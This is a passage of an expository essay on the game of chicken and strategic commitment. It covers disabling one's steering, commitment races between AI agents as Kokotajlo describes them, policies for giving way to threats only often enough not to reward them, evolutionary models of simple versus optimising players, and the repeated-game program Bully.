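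Most of a driver's decisions are not games of chicken. Moving from the mixed equilibrium to a certain win raises his payoff by 1.1. If making himself less intelligent lowers his payoff by only 0.05 in each ordinary decision, 22 of those decisions cancel the gain. Even a driver who gives up only his steering wheel will be unable to steer at the next bend.

People other than the opponent may also see the performance. Kahn thought a reckless leader who convinced others of his madness would have a bargaining advantage, because they would have to give in or accept the risk of annihilation. But he said the United States couldn't use this method, because its nuclear threats had to both look and be prudent to be consistent with its other policies. He pointed out that it was a democracy in an alliance of democracies, and allies have good reason to worry about a partner who seems insane.

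### Dulling the mind or binding one move

Committing to a single move is usually better than lowering one's intelligence. A driver who throws out his steering wheel can still sound his horn, brace himself and judge when to brake. A drunk driver does all of these badly and may swerve anyway. A sober driver can also make the commitment conditional, for example with a steering lock that opens if the other driver turns out to be asleep, whereas a drunk driver can't sober up when he needs to.

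Drinking does seem to have an advantage when the opponent might not be watching. Suppose the opponent goes straight unless she notices the driver's handicap, and a drunk driver goes straight one time in five. If she notices 70% of the time, the drunk driver averages −0.7, compared with −2.3 for a driver without a steering wheel and −1 for a sober driver who swerves. The drunk driver does better than both whenever the chance that she notices is between 60% and 90%, because he often swerves when she has missed the signs. But the benefit comes from the unpredictability of his move, not from his loss of judgement. A sober driver would do just as well with a steering lock that engages at random one time in five.

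Lowering one's intelligence can be the better choice when it is unclear which move to rule out. Parfit's owner could have destroyed the only key to his safe, but the robber might have suspected that there was another and started shooting to find out. The robber would also still have had a witness to deal with. An intelligent man who can't open his safe may yet think of a way, and a robber who knows this has a reason to keep hurting him. The drug works against demands the owner hasn't foreseen, because it stops him from responding usefully to any of them.

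This advantage depends on the details of the robbery. The drug wears off quickly, the police are coming, and the robber needs the owner's help. If the robber could have opened the safe himself, the drug would have made the owner easier to rob.

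## How a capable opponent can respond

The driver who threw out his steering wheel gained because his opponent kept hers. If she understands the trick, she can use it too, and each must then decide whether to throw out the wheel without knowing what the other has decided.

### When both drivers can disable their steering

Suppose each driver decides privately, before the encounter, whether to disable the steering, and each then sees what the other chose. If only one driver has disabled it, the other swerves. If both have, they crash. If neither has, they play the mixed equilibrium of ordinary chicken, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1.

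| | B keeps the steering | B disables it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the steering** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, +1 |
| **A disables it** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is another game of chicken, with disabling the steering in place of going straight. It has two equilibria in which exactly one driver disables the steering and wins. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. If B disables the steering with probability d, A can expect:

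- from disabling it: (1 − d)(+1) + d(−10) = 1 − 11d
- from keeping it: (1 − d)(−0.1) + d(−1) = −0.1 − 0.9d

These are equal when d = 11/101, or about 10.9%. Each driver's expected payoff is then −20/101, or about −0.198, so the option nearly doubles the loss each expects from ordinary chicken.

The option to disable the steering also nearly doubles the number of crashes, from 1% of encounters to about 2%. Out of 10,000 encounters, both drivers disable their steering in about 119, and all of these end in a crash. Both keep it in about 7,940, and about 79 of these end in a crash because both drivers go straight anyway. Neither driver can escape this by giving up the option alone, because an opponent who knew he had given it up would always disable her steering.

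Each driver's expected payoff falls as the drivers get more chances to disable their steering. If they get two chances, and see after the first what the other has done, the same algebra gives each of them about −0.29. With nine chances, each expects −0.76. As the number of chances grows, the figure approaches −1, which is what a driver gets by always swerving for an opponent who always goes straight.

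An agreement to swerve doesn't help if it still allows the drivers to disable their steering first. Two drivers who could rely on each other to swerve would get 0 each. If they can still disable their steering, each does so one time in ten and expects −0.1, the same as without the agreement.

### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes commitment races, a more general contest of this kind in which each side hurries to bind itself before it learns that the other has done so. Kokotajlo was worried about advanced AI systems, but his argument applies to any agent that chooses purely by expected consequences and ignores how a situation came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats. Whichever of them commits first can therefore largely control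 what the other does.

An agent commits "first" in this sense if it binds itself before learning about the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time. It may therefore act without knowing what the other has committed to.

1. An agent that learns its opponent is committed to going straight will swerve.
2. An opponent that expects this has a reason to commit.
3. So the agent may do better to bind itself before looking at what the opponent has done.
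4. Careful thought about the opponent can reveal the same thing as looking. So the agent may also do better to bind itself before it has thought very much.

Both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to stop learning before the other does. Kokotajlo therefore doesn't accept the objection that intelligent agents would foresee a disastrous commitment. They might be intelligent enough to foresee it, but commit before thinking it through.

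In his main example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. The two often agree, but they differ if, for example, A and B are dividing $100 and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A $66.67 and B $33.33, because each then gets two-thirds of its maximum. If A has bound itself to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to $116.67. Each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war over a difference they could have discussed beforehand.

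As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't bind herself to carrying out the threat. People can rarely make such commitments at will, but a program that can rewrite its own code might be able to.

One reader of the essay suggested wearing a blindfold as a defense against an opponent who might throw out his steering wheel. If a driver can't see whether her opponent still has his wheel, he gains nothing by throwing it out. If both wear blindfolds, they are playing ordinary chicken again. But he has to notice the blindfold before he throws out the wheel, and she won't be able to see if his steering jams by accident. Kokotajlo replied that whether a blindfold helps depends on what each driver expects of the other, so they can still guess wrong and crash.

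### Whether very capable agents would avoid the race

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent get into commitment races. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably cope, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build will be rational in this sense. Under standard theories of rational choice, a player should choose a best response, which rewards an opponent for committing first.

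*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. They only have to commit before looking at each other's commitments, and they can usually delay looking until they have thought the matter through. Neither can then count on the other having seen its ultimatum, so both have a reason to demand about half of whatever they are dividing.

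In the post's example, each side demands 51% of a pie. Each side destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share ends up below 51%. Both end up with 47%. Under this rule, each point that both sides demand above 50% leaves each of them three points worse off, so if both demanded 60%, they would get only 20% each. A small misjudgement therefore loses each side only a few points, but a large one can lose them most of their share. Chicken has no equivalent of demanding 51%, because a driver can only swerve or go straight.

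After a day or so, the post's author became less confident in the plan and put its chance of working at 75%. The plan requires each side to work out a sensible commitment without imagining the other so accurately that the other's commitment starts to influence its own.

Updateless decision theory seems to offer another way out, because an agent that keeps to its policy whatever it learns doesn't have to rush to commit itself for fear of being swayed later. Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the agent still has to decide how much its moves should depend on what its opponent does. If they depend on it heavily, the opponent can exploit this, but if they don't, the agent may crash. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to anything it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this,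 but replied that what the earlier self would have wanted depends on its initial beliefs, and different agents may start with different ones.

Suppose two updateless drivers each start out believing there is a 5% chance that the other will go straight whatever happens. By the 10% rule, each adopts a policy of always going straight. They crash, although each chose correctly given what it believed. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, describes such agents as back in simultaneous chicken, because neither agent's choice depends on the other's.

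Greater intelligence may not remove the problem. Soto compares a superintelligence that wants to beat a person at Go with one that wants to beat a copy of itself. The first task gets easier as the superintelligence improves, but the second doesn't, because the copy improves too. In bargaining, more intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to take a little more than their share. Nobody has shown which ability would improve faster. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

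### Giving way most of the time

A driver who always swerves for cars that can't steer gives other people a reason to disable their steering. But if she never swerves for them, she crashes into every one she meets, just as a car with a rock on the accelerator would. Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes giving way just often enough that the other side doesn't profit from its commitment.

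The idea comes from Yudkowsky's treatment of the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair and the first offers her $4, keeping $6. She accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the first player averages slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would have earned him. If he offers only $1, she accepts about 55% of the time. She still collects some money from unfair offers, but the first player doesn't gain by making them.

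In the standard example of chicken, suppose she gives way to a driver without steering with probability y. His expected payoff is then 11y − 10, the same as against an opponent who may not notice the handicap. If both drivers would otherwise have swerved, he would have got 0 by keeping his steering. His gain disappears when y = 10/11, or about 91%, so she should give way slightly less often than that.

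| She gives way | A driver without steering gets | She gets |
|---|---|---|
| always | +1 | −1 |
| 10 times in 11 | 0 | −1.82 |
| half the time | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| never | −10 | −10 |

If she refuses to give way to a car without steering one time in eleven, she loses nothing as long as every driver then keeps his steering. Against a driver who can't steer whatever her policy, she averages about −1.82, compared with −1 if she always gave way. She therefore gains from the policy only if it removes more than 45% of the cars without steering that she would otherwise meet. Suppose that 4% of drivers can't steer through no fault of their own and another 4% would disable their steering if they gained by it. If she always gives way, she averages −0.08 per encounter. If she refuses one time in eleven, the second 4% keep their steering and swerve, and she averages −0.073. If only 1% would have disabled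 their steering, she still averages −0.073 by refusing one time in eleven, but only −0.05 by always giving way.

How often she must refuse also depends on how she treats drivers who can steer. If she normally goes straight and makes them swerve for −1, a driver may be willing to take a greater risk to escape that, and she would have to refuse more than 2 times in 11 to remove his gain. So the policy works better if ordinary drivers can expect fair treatment from her.

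A refusal also has to be final. Samin describes a player who offers $1 out of $10, then offers a fair $5 if the other player refuses. If the other player accepts the $1 half the time and the $5 otherwise, the first player averages $7. Governments and firms, unlike two drivers who have just crashed, often get a second offer.

### Natural rocks and placed rocks

A capable driver gains nothing by refusing to swerve for an opponent whose steering jammed by accident, since he didn't lose control because of how he expected her to respond. An opponent who puts a rock on his accelerator to make her swerve has considered her response, and might not have done so if he had expected her to refuse. She would therefore do best to swerve when he lost control by accident and refuse when he gave it up to pressure her.

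Any sensible driver swerves for a boulder that suddenly rolls towards her car, but if she always swerves for boulders, other players have a reason to look like boulders. When a reader raised this problem, Samin answered that the agent he had in mind swerves for natural boulders but not for those that somebody created, or turned himself into, to influence such agents. A player can't get round this by sending someone else. Another reader gave the example of customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate and whose job is to send complainants away empty-handed. In Samin's view, the player to refuse is the company that gave them those orders.

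An unwelcome demand may come with a warning rather than a threat. Parfit distinguished a threat, which would be worse for both sides if the speaker carried it out, from a warning, which would be worse only for the listener. A landlord can replace a tenant who doesn't pay, so eviction is a warning, and Samin's agent pays the rent. Similarly, refusing to swerve can't change what a driver does if he really doesn't mind crashing, unless he made himself that way to win at chicken.

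In this example, 4% of her opponents are naturally handicapped and another 4% would disable their steering if they gained by it. She gets 0 from every other encounter. Her possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy towards cars that can't steer | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always give way | −0.08 |
| Give way just under 10 times in 11 | −0.073 |
| Never give way | −0.40 |
| Give way to natural handicaps, refuse deliberate ones | −0.04 |

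The last policy is the best, but she has to tell the two kinds of handicap apart. Her judgement doesn't have to be perfect. If she goes straight at every car she thinks somebody has tampered with, a driver who disables his own steering gains only if he passes for a genuine case more than 10 times in 11. Mistaking a genuine case for a fake hurts her more. If she does this with 5% of the genuine cases, she averages −1.45 against drivers with jammed steering, instead of −1.

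The policy can fail completely if a deliberate handicap looks exactly like a natural one, because she must then treat them alike. She has to choose among the first three rows of the table, and the driver whose steering jammed by accident may suffer for what other people have done. A reader of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that concealment also defeats itself, because if most of the rocks that players meet are disguised ultimatums, players will come to suspect every rock and refuse it. This helps only after there have been enough disguised rocks for people to notice. It also endangers natural rocks, which may now meet an opponent who refuses to swerve.

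Soon after publishing the post, its author found another weakness, which involves ignorance rather than disguise. Suppose the more capable player makes an exception to her policy and gives way to anyone who committed himself without knowing that she would. The exception seems to benefit her, because it avoids a crash and can't have encouraged a player who didn't know about it. But a player who blunders into a commitment now wins, while one who works out her policy and then makes the same commitment doesn't. The less able player would then regain his advantage, even against an opponent who had thought carefully about how to remove it.

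One possible reply is that even a simple player may have a rough idea of how people react to ultimatums, and that idea may influence him even if he can't predict a capable opponent in detail. If so, her refusals could still deter some people who have never heard of her policy, though not something like a rock, which has no idea of how people react.

### Objections to refusing

The policy deters only people who know about it and believe it. When a car without steering is heading toward her, she has the same motive to back down as a driver who has merely resolved to go straight. Her record is also weak evidence. A driver who refuses to give way one time in eleven has a 39% chance of giving way in all of her first ten such encounters, just as someone who always gives way would. One of Samin's readers asked how anybody could announce such a policy without being accused of gambling with lives.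 Another suggested publishing statistics on one's past decisions, but those would take a long time to accumulate, and every refusal among them would be a crash.

The two sides may also disagree about what is fair. Suppose a driver without steering believes he has the right of way and the other driver should swerve. She thinks they should both have swerved, so she refuses to swerve one time in eleven. He averages 0 and she averages −1.82, although neither was trying to exploit the other. In the ultimatum game, a modest disagreement wastes little money. If he thinks $6 is his fair share and she thinks $5 is, they lose the $10 one time in six. A reader of Samin's post warned that the waste could be far greater in complicated real disputes unless people revised their ideas of fairness after a refusal. But someone who revises them too readily can be exploited again.

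Yudkowsky suggested a gentler way to handle such disagreements. Each side starts with the outcome it thinks is fair, then accepts outcomes that are increasingly bad for itself and also slightly worse for the other side, until they reach one they can agree on. Neither gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness, and they avoid a fight. DiGiovanni objects that a player who expects the other to back down may not want to take part, because ruling out the worst outcome gives the other player less to fear and might lead it to demand more.

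The hardest objection to answer is that refusing is itself a commitment, since the driver wants others to adjust to a policy that doesn't adjust to them. DiGiovanni points out that the driver can't be sure they will. If she won't adjust to them for fear of being exploited, they may refuse to adjust to her for the same reason.

A player who refuses threats accepts an occasional crash to discourage them, but a player who makes threats can also accept one to keep his threats effective. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) describes a player who threatens to destroy both sides unless the other cooperates while he defects. He will carry out the threat even against a rock, which can't give in, so that his other victims keep believing they had better surrender. The post raises the question of whether an opponent who knows all this should still refuse and let him destroy them both.

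The two positions may not be equally strong. Potential victims can sometimes cooperate against whoever threatens them, and DiGiovanni notes that more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. That makes unfair demands riskier, but it doesn't determine the outcome of any particular encounter. If the threatening player disables his steering before learning that his opponent will refuse, and she adopts her policy before learning what he has done, they are in a commitment race too, and they crash one time in eleven.

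## Evolutionary models of simple and optimising players

The drivers in the last three sections chose their moves, their bluffs and sometimes their handicaps. In an evolutionary model, individuals inherit a way of behaving and meet each other at random. Their payoffs measure reproductive success, so they don't need preferences, and a way of behaving does well if it becomes more common.

### Hawks and doves

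In "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973), the biologists Maynard Smith and Price analysed a form of chicken in which two animals compete for a resource that adds V to the reproductive success of whichever gets it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or its opponent backs down, while a dove retreats at once if attacked.

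In the usual version, a hawk takes all of V from a dove, and two doves get V/2 each on average. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win V or suffer an injury that lowers its payoff by C, for an average of (V − C)/2. If V is 2 and C is 20, subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the payoffs in the standard example of chicken. This subtraction doesn't affect which type grows faster.

In most of these models, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population's average. Suppose a share h of the animals are hawks and the rest are doves.

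1. A hawk averages 1 − 11h and a dove averages −h, as in the calculation for the mixed equilibrium.
2. When h is 1%, hawks average +0.89 and doves −0.01, so the hawks' share grows quickly.
3. At 5%, hawks still average +0.45, but they now meet each other more often.
4. At 10%, both types average −0.1 and the shares stop changing.
5. At 20%, hawks average −1.2 and doves −0.2, so the hawks' share shrinks back towards 10%.

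The first hawk in a population of doves does very well, but its descendants end up with the same payoff as everyone else, which is lower than the 0 the doves got before the hawks arrived.

### Unresponsive players among optimisers

Doves swerve for everyone, so hawks don't need anyone to recognise them. The original claim is about optimisers, who go straight if they expect the other driver to swerve. Suppose optimisers can recognise unresponsive players, who always go straight, and that two optimisers who meet play the mixed equilibrium, scoring −0.1 each on average. An optimiser then swerves for an unresponsive player, and two unresponsive players crash.

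| Share of unresponsive players | An unresponsive player averages | An optimiser averages |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0% | +1 | −0.1 |
| 5% | +0.45 | −0.145 |
| 10.9% | −0.198 | −0.198 |
| 20% | −1.2 | −0.28 |

The share of unresponsive players in the population settles at 10.9%, equal to the probability that each driver disables the steering when both have that option. Neither optimisers nor unresponsive players can drive out the other type.

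Players who always swerve die out because they earn less than optimisers who recognise them, whatever the mix of types. The only unresponsive players who survive are therefore those who always go straight.

The result changes if optimisers know how common each type is but can't tell which type they are facing. If fewer than 10% of the population are unresponsive players, who always go straight, the optimisers go straight just often enough to bring the overall rate of going straight to 10%. Everyone then averages −0.1, so the unresponsive players neither spread nor decline. If more than 10% are unresponsive, the optimisers always swerve and earn more than the unresponsive players, whose share then falls. Unresponsive players therefore have an advantage over optimisers only if the optimisers sometimes recognise them.

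Optimisers don't have to recognise unresponsive players often. Suppose they recognise an unresponsive player with probability v and never mistake another optimiser for one. They swerve for the players they recognise, and adjust how often they go straight against the rest so that 10% of those opponents go straight. The two types then have equal payoffs when the unresponsive share is 1.1/(20 − 9.9v), which is 10.9% with perfect recognition, 7.3% if optimisers recognise half of the unresponsive players, and 5.8% if they recognise one in ten. But the difference in payoffs that moves the share towards this level shrinks as v falls, so with poor recognition the share would change very slowly.

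Banerjee and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, studied simple and optimising players in games in general. As Mohlin (2009) describes their work in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, some players are programmed to use fixed strategies and others optimise. The model covers both optimisers who know their opponent's strategy and optimisers who know only how common each strategy is. Mohlin cites it as an example of limited rationality giving an advantage, provided that the other players can observe the limitation.

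*Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players* (Banerjee and Weibull, 1993) examined players who adjust their behaviour to some visible characteristic of the opponent. In some published examples, such players had led a population away from equilibrium play. Banerjee and Weibull found that these examples weren't robust, and that the link between selection and equilibrium still holds in a slightly more complicated form. The population with 10.9% unresponsive players is at least consistent with this, because its behaviour is an equilibrium of the larger game in which each player first picks a type, though not of chicken itself.

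The exact share of unresponsive players depends on what two optimisers do when they meet. Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, objected to an early version of Banerjee and Weibull's work because it assumed that smart players reach an equilibrium with each other, which rationality alone doesn't ensure. If two optimisers could coordinate on which of them swerves, they would average 0 instead of −0.1, and the unresponsive share would settle at 10%.

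The assumption that players meet at random also matters. Offspring often live near their relatives, so unresponsive players may meet their own kind more often than by chance. Suppose each type has an extra probability r of meeting its own type. A rare unresponsive player then averages 1 − 11r, while optimisers still average −0.1. If r is above 10%, unresponsive players can't start to spread, however well optimisers recognise them.

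Unresponsive players also do worse when the situation varies. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) modelled "obstinate" players, whose demands don't depend on the opponent, and "sophisticated" players, who adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. Players in the model may recognise each other's strategies. When the amount to be divided is certain, selection favours obstinate players who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split. When the environment is noisy enough, sophisticated players also appear.

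Something similar happens in chicken if the road is sometimes blocked. Suppose the road is blocked in 5% of encounters, and optimisers can see when it is. In those encounters, going straight has a payoff of −10 and swerving has a payoff of 0, whatever the other driver does. The stable share of players who always go straight then falls from 10.9% to 5.7%. If the road is blocked in 10% of encounters, these players die out.

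### Whether better reasoners take over

Stahl wanted to know whether evolution could justify game theorists' assumption that players are extremely intelligent. His model has a "dumb" type for each possible move, which always makes that move, and a series of "smart" types. A smart-1 player knows how common each dumb type is and only makes moves that could be a best response to some population consistent with that knowledge. A smart-2 player also knows what the smart-1 players will do, and so on. If several moves qualify, the player chooses among them using an inherited ranking. Players can't see their opponents' types.

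In chicken, a smart-1 player swerves if more than 10% of the population are dumb players who always go straight, and goes straight if more than 90% are dumb players who always swerve. Otherwise, either move could be a best response, so he follows his inherited ranking and behaves like one of the dumb players, despite knowing more than they do.

Stahl proved that if the overall pattern of play settles down, no level of smartness dies out or takes over. A dumb player whose fixed move suits the population earns as much as a smart player who works out the same move, so "being right is just as good as being smart", as Stahl put it. If there is a highest level of smartness, the dumb players can't die out even if the pattern never settles. Stahl left open whether smart players could die out, and whether ever smarter players could take over if there were no highest level.

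He acknowledged that a single, unchanging game favours dumb players, and thought it reasonable to expect smart players to do better if the game varied. But he argued that this comparison would be unfair, because even simple animals can tell objects apart. If a dumb type could inherit a separate fixed move for each of a limited number of games, it would again do as well as a smart one.

Stahl also considered what happens if greater intelligence reduces a player's payoff, as it would if a larger brain needed more food. If the reduction is large enough, the smart players die out. In the chicken population whose optimisers can't recognise anyone, even a tiny reduction eliminates them if both fixed types are present, because one of the fixed types always makes the best move without incurring the reduction. Optimisers that recognise unresponsive players survive. With a reduction of 0.1 per encounter,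 the unresponsive share rises only from 10.9% to 11.9%.

Optimisers can also do badly because their information is out of date. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) studies players who inherit the rule of choosing the best reply to the previous period's population. They do not always drive out players with a dominated strategy, one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

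Chicken has no dominated move, but the rule works badly there too. Suppose nearly everyone follows it and everyone swerved last time. They now all go straight and crash, scoring −10 each. Next time they all swerve and score 0, and the cycle repeats, so they average −5. A player who always swerves averages −0.5, and even one who always goes straight averages −4.5.

Mohlin used a model that psychologists and economists developed to explain how people play unfamiliar games. A type 0 player picks a move at random. A type 1 player assumes that everyone else is type 0 and plays a best response. A type 2 player assumes that everyone else is type 0 or type 1, knows the true ratio of the two, and plays a best response to that mixture. Higher types continue the pattern. In chicken, type 0 goes straight half the time. With the standard payoffs, type 1 therefore swerves, and type 2 goes straight if type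 0 makes up less than a fifth of the players of types 0 and 1, and otherwise swerves.

Mohlin proved that when types are hidden, no population of a single type is stable in games like hawk–dove. If everyone were type 0, a type 1 player would earn more by swerving. If everyone were type 1, they would all swerve, and a type 2 player could go straight and get +1. If almost everyone were type 2, they would usually all make the same move, and a player who made the other move would earn more.

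A population that starts with all the types settles into a mix where 10% of all moves are "straight", such as 4% type 0, 88% type 1 and 8% type 2. In this example, type 1 players swerve and type 2 players go straight, so the better reasoners are more aggressive. But everyone averages −0.1, so neither type gains from its level of reasoning.

The result depends on leaving out a perfect optimiser. When Mohlin added a type that correctly predicts everyone's behaviour, including that of its own type, the stable set included a population made up entirely of that type. So simple and sophisticated reasoners can coexist in hawk–dove, but they don't have to. In the published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (2012), Mohlin again found that lower types coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions.

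### When better reasoners can see their opponents' level

In Mohlin's other version, players can recognise opponents of lower types but not those of higher types. Two players of the same type recognise each other and play an equilibrium. He concluded that in games like hawk–dove, type 0 dies out and all the other types become equally common, if there are at least two types above type 0 and the payoffs are like those of the standard example.

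It is doubtful that this holds for chicken. The proof replaces the game with a simpler one that has the same best responses. In the simpler game, both players get 0 whenever they make different moves, whereas in chicken one gets +1 and the other −1. The difference in payoffs matters here because a player's type affects what the opponent does.

If we leave out type 0 and assume that type 2 expects opponents it can't identify to swerve, the standard payoffs give the player named on the left the following.

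| | vs type 1 | vs type 2 | vs type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Type 2** | +1 | −0.1 | +1 |
| **Type 3** | +1 | −1 | −0.1 |

Type 2 does at least as well as the other types against every opponent, so the shares don't become equal. It beats type 3 because it mistakes type 3 for a simpler player and goes straight, and type 3 predicts this and swerves. Type 1 also misunderstands types 2 and 3, but its mistake makes it swerve, so it loses to both.

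Mohlin writes that lower types have a "commitment advantage" in a different game, the travelers' dilemma. Two players each name a whole number from, say, 2 to 200. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2, because a player always gains by going slightly lower than the opponent.

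A type 1 player names 196, the best response to random choices. A type 2 player who recognises him names 195 and gets 197, leaving him with 193. When two type 2 players meet, they recognise each other, play the equilibrium and get 2 each. Type 1 players can therefore spread when type 2 players are common, because their matches don't fall to the equilibrium. But the type 2 player still gets more when the two types meet, whereas in chicken the unresponsive player gains at the optimiser's expense.

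If players cannot see each other's types, only those who reason far enough to reach the equilibrium survive in the travelers' dilemma. Mohlin places this game in a class where each player gains by being slightly more cunning than the other. His example is a report about two chimpanzees, Belle and the dominant Rock. Belle knew where an experimenter had hidden food but stopped uncovering it when Rock was nearby, so Rock began to search wherever she sat. She then sat further from the food, and he learned to look away until she moved. Selection in such contests would favour intelligence, and no animal's overall success depends on chicken alone.

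### Distorted preferences with intact reasoning

An optimiser can also go straight because its preferences don't match its payoffs. Economists have studied this by letting preferences evolve. Each player chooses what it prefers, but its number of offspring depends on the real payoffs. Heifetz and colleagues, whose result about hiring delegates appeared earlier, showed that for almost every game and family of distortions they considered, selection doesn't eliminate the distortions, as long as players see each other's preferences and types with higher payoffs grow faster. The same family can also include harmful distortions.

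One of their examples is a player who adds a fraction of the opponent's payoff to its own. The fraction is positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful player. Their theorem doesn't cover games with only two moves, but the example is easy to apply to chicken. Suppose a driver like this meets an ordinary optimiser and they play the mixed equilibrium if there is one. If the fraction is a, the driver is indifferent between moves when the opponent goes straight with probability p = (1 − a)/(10(1 + a)). The driver's own chance of going straight stays at 10%, so its real payoff is 0.1 − 2p.

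| Weight on the opponent's payoff | The opponent goes straight | The driver's real payoff |
|---|---|---|
| +1/3 (altruistic) | 5% of the time | 0 |
| 0 (selfish) | 10% of the time | −0.1 |
| −1/3 (mildly spiteful) | 20% of the time | −0.3 |
| −0.8 (very spiteful) | 90% of the time | −1.7 |
| below −9/11, about −0.82 | never | +1 |

A driver in the last row would rather crash than swerve, so the opponent always gives way. But selection acting on small changes could not easily produce this driver, because a selfish population would have to pass through milder forms of spite, each of which does worse than the one before. Mild altruism is an advantage from the start, because the opponent has to go straight less often to keep the altruist indifferent.

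Overconfidence has a similar effect. A driver who believes the danger is half its true size averages −0.3, like the mildly spiteful driver and the delegate who counted a crash as −5. A driver who divides every danger by more than ten always goes straight, because he never sees a risk above 10%, and he gets +1 from opponents who recognise his overconfidence. Heifetz and colleagues list overconfidence among the biases that could survive selection in earlier models. In chicken, mild overconfidence is harmful if the players use the mixed equilibrium, and extreme overconfidence helps only while it is rare and visible.

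In simulations of chicken itself, aggressive preferences have done better than altruistic ones. In Possajennikov's *Cooperative prisoners and aggressive chickens*, players learned strategies that suited their preferences while selection slowly changed which preferences were common. When players could see each other's preferences, "hawkish" and "selfish" types remained at the end. *Cooperation and Competition*, a later version of the study, reports that the players settled into a pattern of never both swerving.

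This differs from the table because the players learned to coordinate instead of using the mixed equilibrium. If two selfish players always coordinate so that one goes straight and the other swerves, they average 0, and a mild altruist has little to gain. Hawkish players then spread until they make up 10% of the population, and everyone averages −0.1. This result is consistent with Possajennikov's finding that the outcome is as efficient as the symmetric equilibrium.

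Most of these results require players to see each other's preferences. Mohlin mentions several models, including a 2007 one by Dekel and colleagues, in which preferences that don't match reproductive success can survive if others know about them. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which distortions survive even though others see them only imperfectly, but say that technical problems prevent a general analysis of such cases. If nobody in a population playing chicken can see preferences, a rare hawkish player has no advantage over the optimisers, just like an unresponsive player whom others don't recognise.

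Mohlin repeats a warning by the economist Larry Samuelson that modellers need a good reason to assume such visibility, since otherwise they can explain the survival of almost any departure from rational behaviour. Mohlin's reason is that understanding others well includes recognising how simpler players think. This is plausible for reasoning ability, but it gives less support for assuming that an animal can see what another wants.

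Visible types can also be imitated. Suppose a new type looks exactly like an unresponsive player but recognises the real ones and swerves for them. It gets +1 against optimisers, as unresponsive players do, but only loses 1 against an unresponsive player, whereas two unresponsive players lose 10 each. The mimics therefore spread at the expense of the unresponsive players, and optimisers who adapt will eventually stop swerving for everything that looks unresponsive. The share of 10.9% is stable only if such mimics can't arise or optimisers can detect them.

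### Inherited handicaps and chosen ones

The survival of unresponsive players does not by itself give a driver a reason to disable his steering. Once they settle at 10.9% of the population, both types average −0.198, so he gains nothing by changing type. The drivers he meets may also be a different mix from the one in the model.

The model's payoffs may also differ from a person's own. Selection depends on the average number of offspring across everyone who carries a trait, including those who crash. A type of unresponsive player that wins 89% of its encounters and crashes in the other 11% can persist with an average payoff of −0.198. A person has only one life and may dread a crash far more than its effect on his expected number of descendants would justify. If he counts a crash as −1000 instead of −10, the same record gives him an average of about −108.

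Individuals in the models also inherit their type at birth. They don't have to recognise that an encounter is a game of chicken, choose which ability to give up, or convince an opponent that the loss is real. An inherited type can have the right kind of rigidity because individuals with other kinds left fewer descendants. Someone who handicaps himself has not been through this selection, and may end up always swerving.

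## Computer programs playing chicken

Two programs can play each other thousands of times, so an adaptive program can use its own payoffs to learn to swerve, even if it never detects that its opponent is unresponsive.

### A program that never swerves

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, studied programs that influence each other only through their moves. They had in mind auctions of radio spectrum, where the law forbids bidders to negotiate but a bid can still carry a threat. One of their test games was chicken, with these payoffs:

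| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **A goes straight** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A crash is much milder here than in the standard example. Against an opponent who goes straight, crashing scores only 0.5 less than swerving, so going straight makes sense whenever the opponent is less than 50% likely to go straight.

One program, Bully, chooses a single move before the match and repeats it in every round, whatever the opponent does. To choose, it works out the opponent's best response to each possible move and its own resulting payoff. If Bully always swerved, the opponent would do best to go straight, and Bully would get 1.5. If Bully always went straight, the opponent would do best to swerve, and Bully would get 3.5. So Bully always goes straight. It plays exactly like the rock, although choosing the move took some knowledge of both sides' payoffs.

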